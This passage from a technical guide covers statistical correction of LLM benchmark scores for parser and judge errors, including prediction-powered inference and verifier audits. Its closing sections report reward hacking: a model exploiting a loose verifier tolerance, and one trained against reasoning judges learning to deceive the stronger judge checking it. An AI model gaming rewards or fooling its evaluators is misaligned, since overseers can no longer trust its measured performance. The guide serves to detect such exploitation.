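In practice the error rates are estimates, so the corrected score is less certain than the raw one. Lee and colleagues derive its approximate variance. For n scored completions and a separate labelled sample with n₁ correct and n₀ wrong completions, it is

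Var(A) = [m(1 − m)/n + (1 − A)²·f₊(1 − f₊)/n₀ + A²·f₋(1 − f₋)/n₁] / (1 − f₊ − f₋)²

With 1,000 scored completions and 200 labelled ones, of which 160 are correct, the 95% interval around 80% is about ±5.4 points. With 50 labels, it widens to about ±9.2 points. The raw score has a narrower interval, ±2.8 points, but it is centered on the wrong value.

The correction divides by J, the factor by which parsing errors shrink the measured difference between models. If J is small, the correction magnifies every error in the estimates. For the testbed's strict rule, J is 0.31, so the correction more than triples the sampling error in the raw score.

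#### When the error rates don't transfer

The formula requires error rates that apply to the completions being scored. The weaker model in the earlier example had a true accuracy of 76%, formatted its answers more tidily than the better model, and scored 75.0%. Correcting that score with the better model's error rates gives 82.9%. The weaker model still ranks first, and its lead grows from 2.6 to 2.9 points.

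Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, reports a real case in which correcting a language model judge's scores with shared error rates made a comparison less accurate. On MMLU-Pro's biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the scores from the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same pair of error rates put Gemma 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19.4 to 49.3 points behind. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so the shared rates were badly wrong for at least one model. Using separate rates put Gemma 0.2 points behind, but the interval ran from 63.5 points behind to 52.8 ahead.

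Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, both with intervals. Using the same rates for both models is hard to defend if the interval for the difference excludes zero, but it can still mislead when the interval includes zero. This happened on the mathematics questions, where the shared correction gave a clear lead to one of two nearly equal models.

Error rates can also vary with difficulty. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 0.6% of correct responses to the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% of those to the hardest quarter. Using error rates measured on easy problems to correct a score on hard ones would therefore remove little of the error.

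### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating the two error rates. It measures how far the parser's scores differ from a person's on a labelled sample, then subtracts the average difference from the parser's overall score:

corrected score = average parser score − average of (parser score − person's score) on the sample

Suppose the parser gives a model 72.4% on 1,000 completions. In a random sample of 200, people mark 160 answers correct and the parser marks 145 correct. The parser's score on the sample is therefore too low by 15/200, or 7.5 points, and adding this to 72.4% gives a corrected score of 79.9%. The 95% interval is about ±4.8 points.

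Kartáč and colleagues used this method in BOULDER, their benchmark of travel questions. They corrected the scores separately for each combination of eight tasks, eight models and three set-ups, using 30 hand-checked extractions per combination. Where the parser was wrong, the annotators also supplied the right value. The method works for any numerical score, so it could also correct the average error in estimated distances and train intervals, which f₊ and f₋ can't describe.

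Thirty labels is a small sample for a single combination. If the parser makes no errors on them, the correction is zero and the interval includes no uncertainty from parsing, even though the parser's true error rate could be nearly 10%. Averages over many combinations are more reliable.

Lee and colleagues prefer to correct with the formula that uses f₊ and f₋ because it stays valid when the labelled sample differs from the test, provided that errors depend only on whether an answer is correct. Prediction-powered inference can be biased in that situation. Fiedler instead favours PPI++, a version of prediction-powered inference that relies less on the parser's or judge's scores, and more on the labels, when the scores are unreliable. In the biology case, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

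Prediction-powered inference with labeled outputs from the model under test seems the better default for parsers. Parser errors depend heavily on how a model writes, so error rates measured on another model usually don't carry over.

### Bounding a score without labels

An evaluator without labels can still show how much the unreadable completions matter. If k of n completions are correct and u are unreadable, counting the unreadable ones first as wrong and then as right gives the range

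k/n to (k + u)/n

The earlier model, with 700 correct and 100 unreadable completions out of 1,000, has a range of 70% to 80%. A second model with 740 correct and 10 unreadable would have a range of 74% to 75%, so either model could be more accurate.

The report has to state what u includes. *Semantic Apertures* (2026), a study of image recognition, includes in u only technical failures that left no scored response, and it counts unreadable responses as wrong at both ends of the range. GPT had one such technical failure in 500 images, which gave a range of 51.4% to 51.6%. The study notes that these ranges are not confidence intervals, since they ignore the uncertainty from testing only some of the possible questions.

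Such ranges are often too wide to be useful. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician Cochran used the same idea for surveys with missing data in 1953 but abandoned it for this reason. In Temkit's study, 7.09% of responses were unreadable, mostly from two of the twelve models. Depending on how those responses are counted, the effect of 0.17 standard deviations could be from 0.03 to 0.32.

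A narrow range doesn't show that a parser is good, because the calculation assumes that every readable answer was scored correctly. A last-number rule finds a number in almost any solution to a word problem, so its range in the testbed would stay near 26.6% and probably exclude the judge's 28.0%. The strict rule's range would run from 9.2% to nearly 70%, because the untrained model omitted the tags in about three-fifths of its responses.

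### What to report

*PetriBench* (2026), a reasoning benchmark, documents its parser well. The parser looks for "Final Answer:" followed by a value of the right type. If it finds none, its only fallback is to take the last value of that type in the text. Responses without a readable answer count as wrong. The benchmark also releases the raw outputs, the extracted answers and a flag for each parsing failure. The fallback can give credit to a truncated response, but anyone can rescore the outputs without it.

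A high parse rate needs this kind of detail to be informative. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reports extracting an answer from 99.9% of 102,048 responses and gives the rate for each model and benchmark. It excludes the remaining 71, too few to affect the overall results. But its search patterns also run on responses in which the judge model found no answer, so they may extract answers that the tested model never gave. Reporting how many answers came from this fallback would show whether that matters.

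The table lists what a report on a reasoning model should include, gives invented entries as examples, and compares the list with the protocol that Gupta and Joshi propose in their survey.

| Item | Example entry | In the survey's protocol? |
|---|---|---|
| Parser and version, including the server's | vLLM 0.20.1, `qwen3`; own script, version 2.1 | yes |
| Order of the rules | last box, then last "Answer:" line | partly, as "extraction configuration" |
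| Answers found by each rule | 95% box, 3% fallback, 2% none | not separately |
| Parse rate for each model | 98% | yes, as coverage and invalid responses |
| Finish reasons | 98.7% stop, 1.3% length | no |
| Token limit | 32,768 | partly, as "output cap" |
| Error rates with intervals | f₋ = 3.1% (1.3–7.1%), from 160 correct answers | yes |
| Range for unreadable completions | 78.4–80.4% | no |
| Saved outputs | all completions and extracted answers | verdicts and code |

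The survey's protocol is designed for training studies, so it covers parsing in less detail and the experiment in more. Under the protocol, researchers report results from several random seeds and more than one model family, include baselines trained with random and format rewards, and test on benchmarks written after the model's training data ended. They also name the evaluation grader separately from the verifier that gave the rewards. A paper that reports a gain from reinforcement learning needs both the parsing details and the experimental details.

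### Repeating the audit during training

An audit done before training can go out of date as the model changes. The testbed's run with the match-anywhere rule as the reward is a small example. The table shows two measurements of the same completions, corrected with the error rates from the 500-completion audit.

| Rule | Before training, raw → corrected | After training, raw → corrected |
|---|---|---|
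| Match anywhere | 37.7% → 27.1% | 49.8% → 42.1% |
| Last number | 25.8% → 27.1% | 33.5% → 35.7% |

The corrected scores agree before training but differ by more than 6 points afterwards, most likely because the match-anywhere rule accepted more wrong answers once training had rewarded them. But the evaluation used only 50 questions, so the gap could be due to chance.

Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training. That is not often enough to catch an error like the loose tolerance in Egashira and colleagues' experiments, which the model learned to exploit within about 50 steps. Audits should therefore be frequent early in training and use fresh completions each time, because old samples can't contain behaviour the model has learned since.

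A practical way to audit a verifier is to label a sample of rewarded completions and a sample of unrewarded ones, then scale up the results. Suppose 600 of 1,000 new completions earned the reward. If 5 of 50 sampled rewarded completions are wrong, that implies 60 wrong completions among the 600. If 10 of 50 sampled unrewarded completions are correct, that implies 80 correct completions among the other 400. The model therefore gave (600 − 60) + 80 = 620 correct answers. The verifier rejected 80 of these, so f₋ is 12.9%, and it accepted 60 of the 380 wrong answers, so f₊ is 15.8%.

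Between audits, developers can plot the reward next to a score that doesn't depend on it, such as a different parser's or a judge's verdicts on held-out questions. If the reward rises and the other score doesn't, they should pause the run and read the rewarded completions. But Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a model trained against reasoning judges learned to produce outputs that also deceived the stronger judge used to check them. People should therefore read some completions at every audit, even when the two scores agree.
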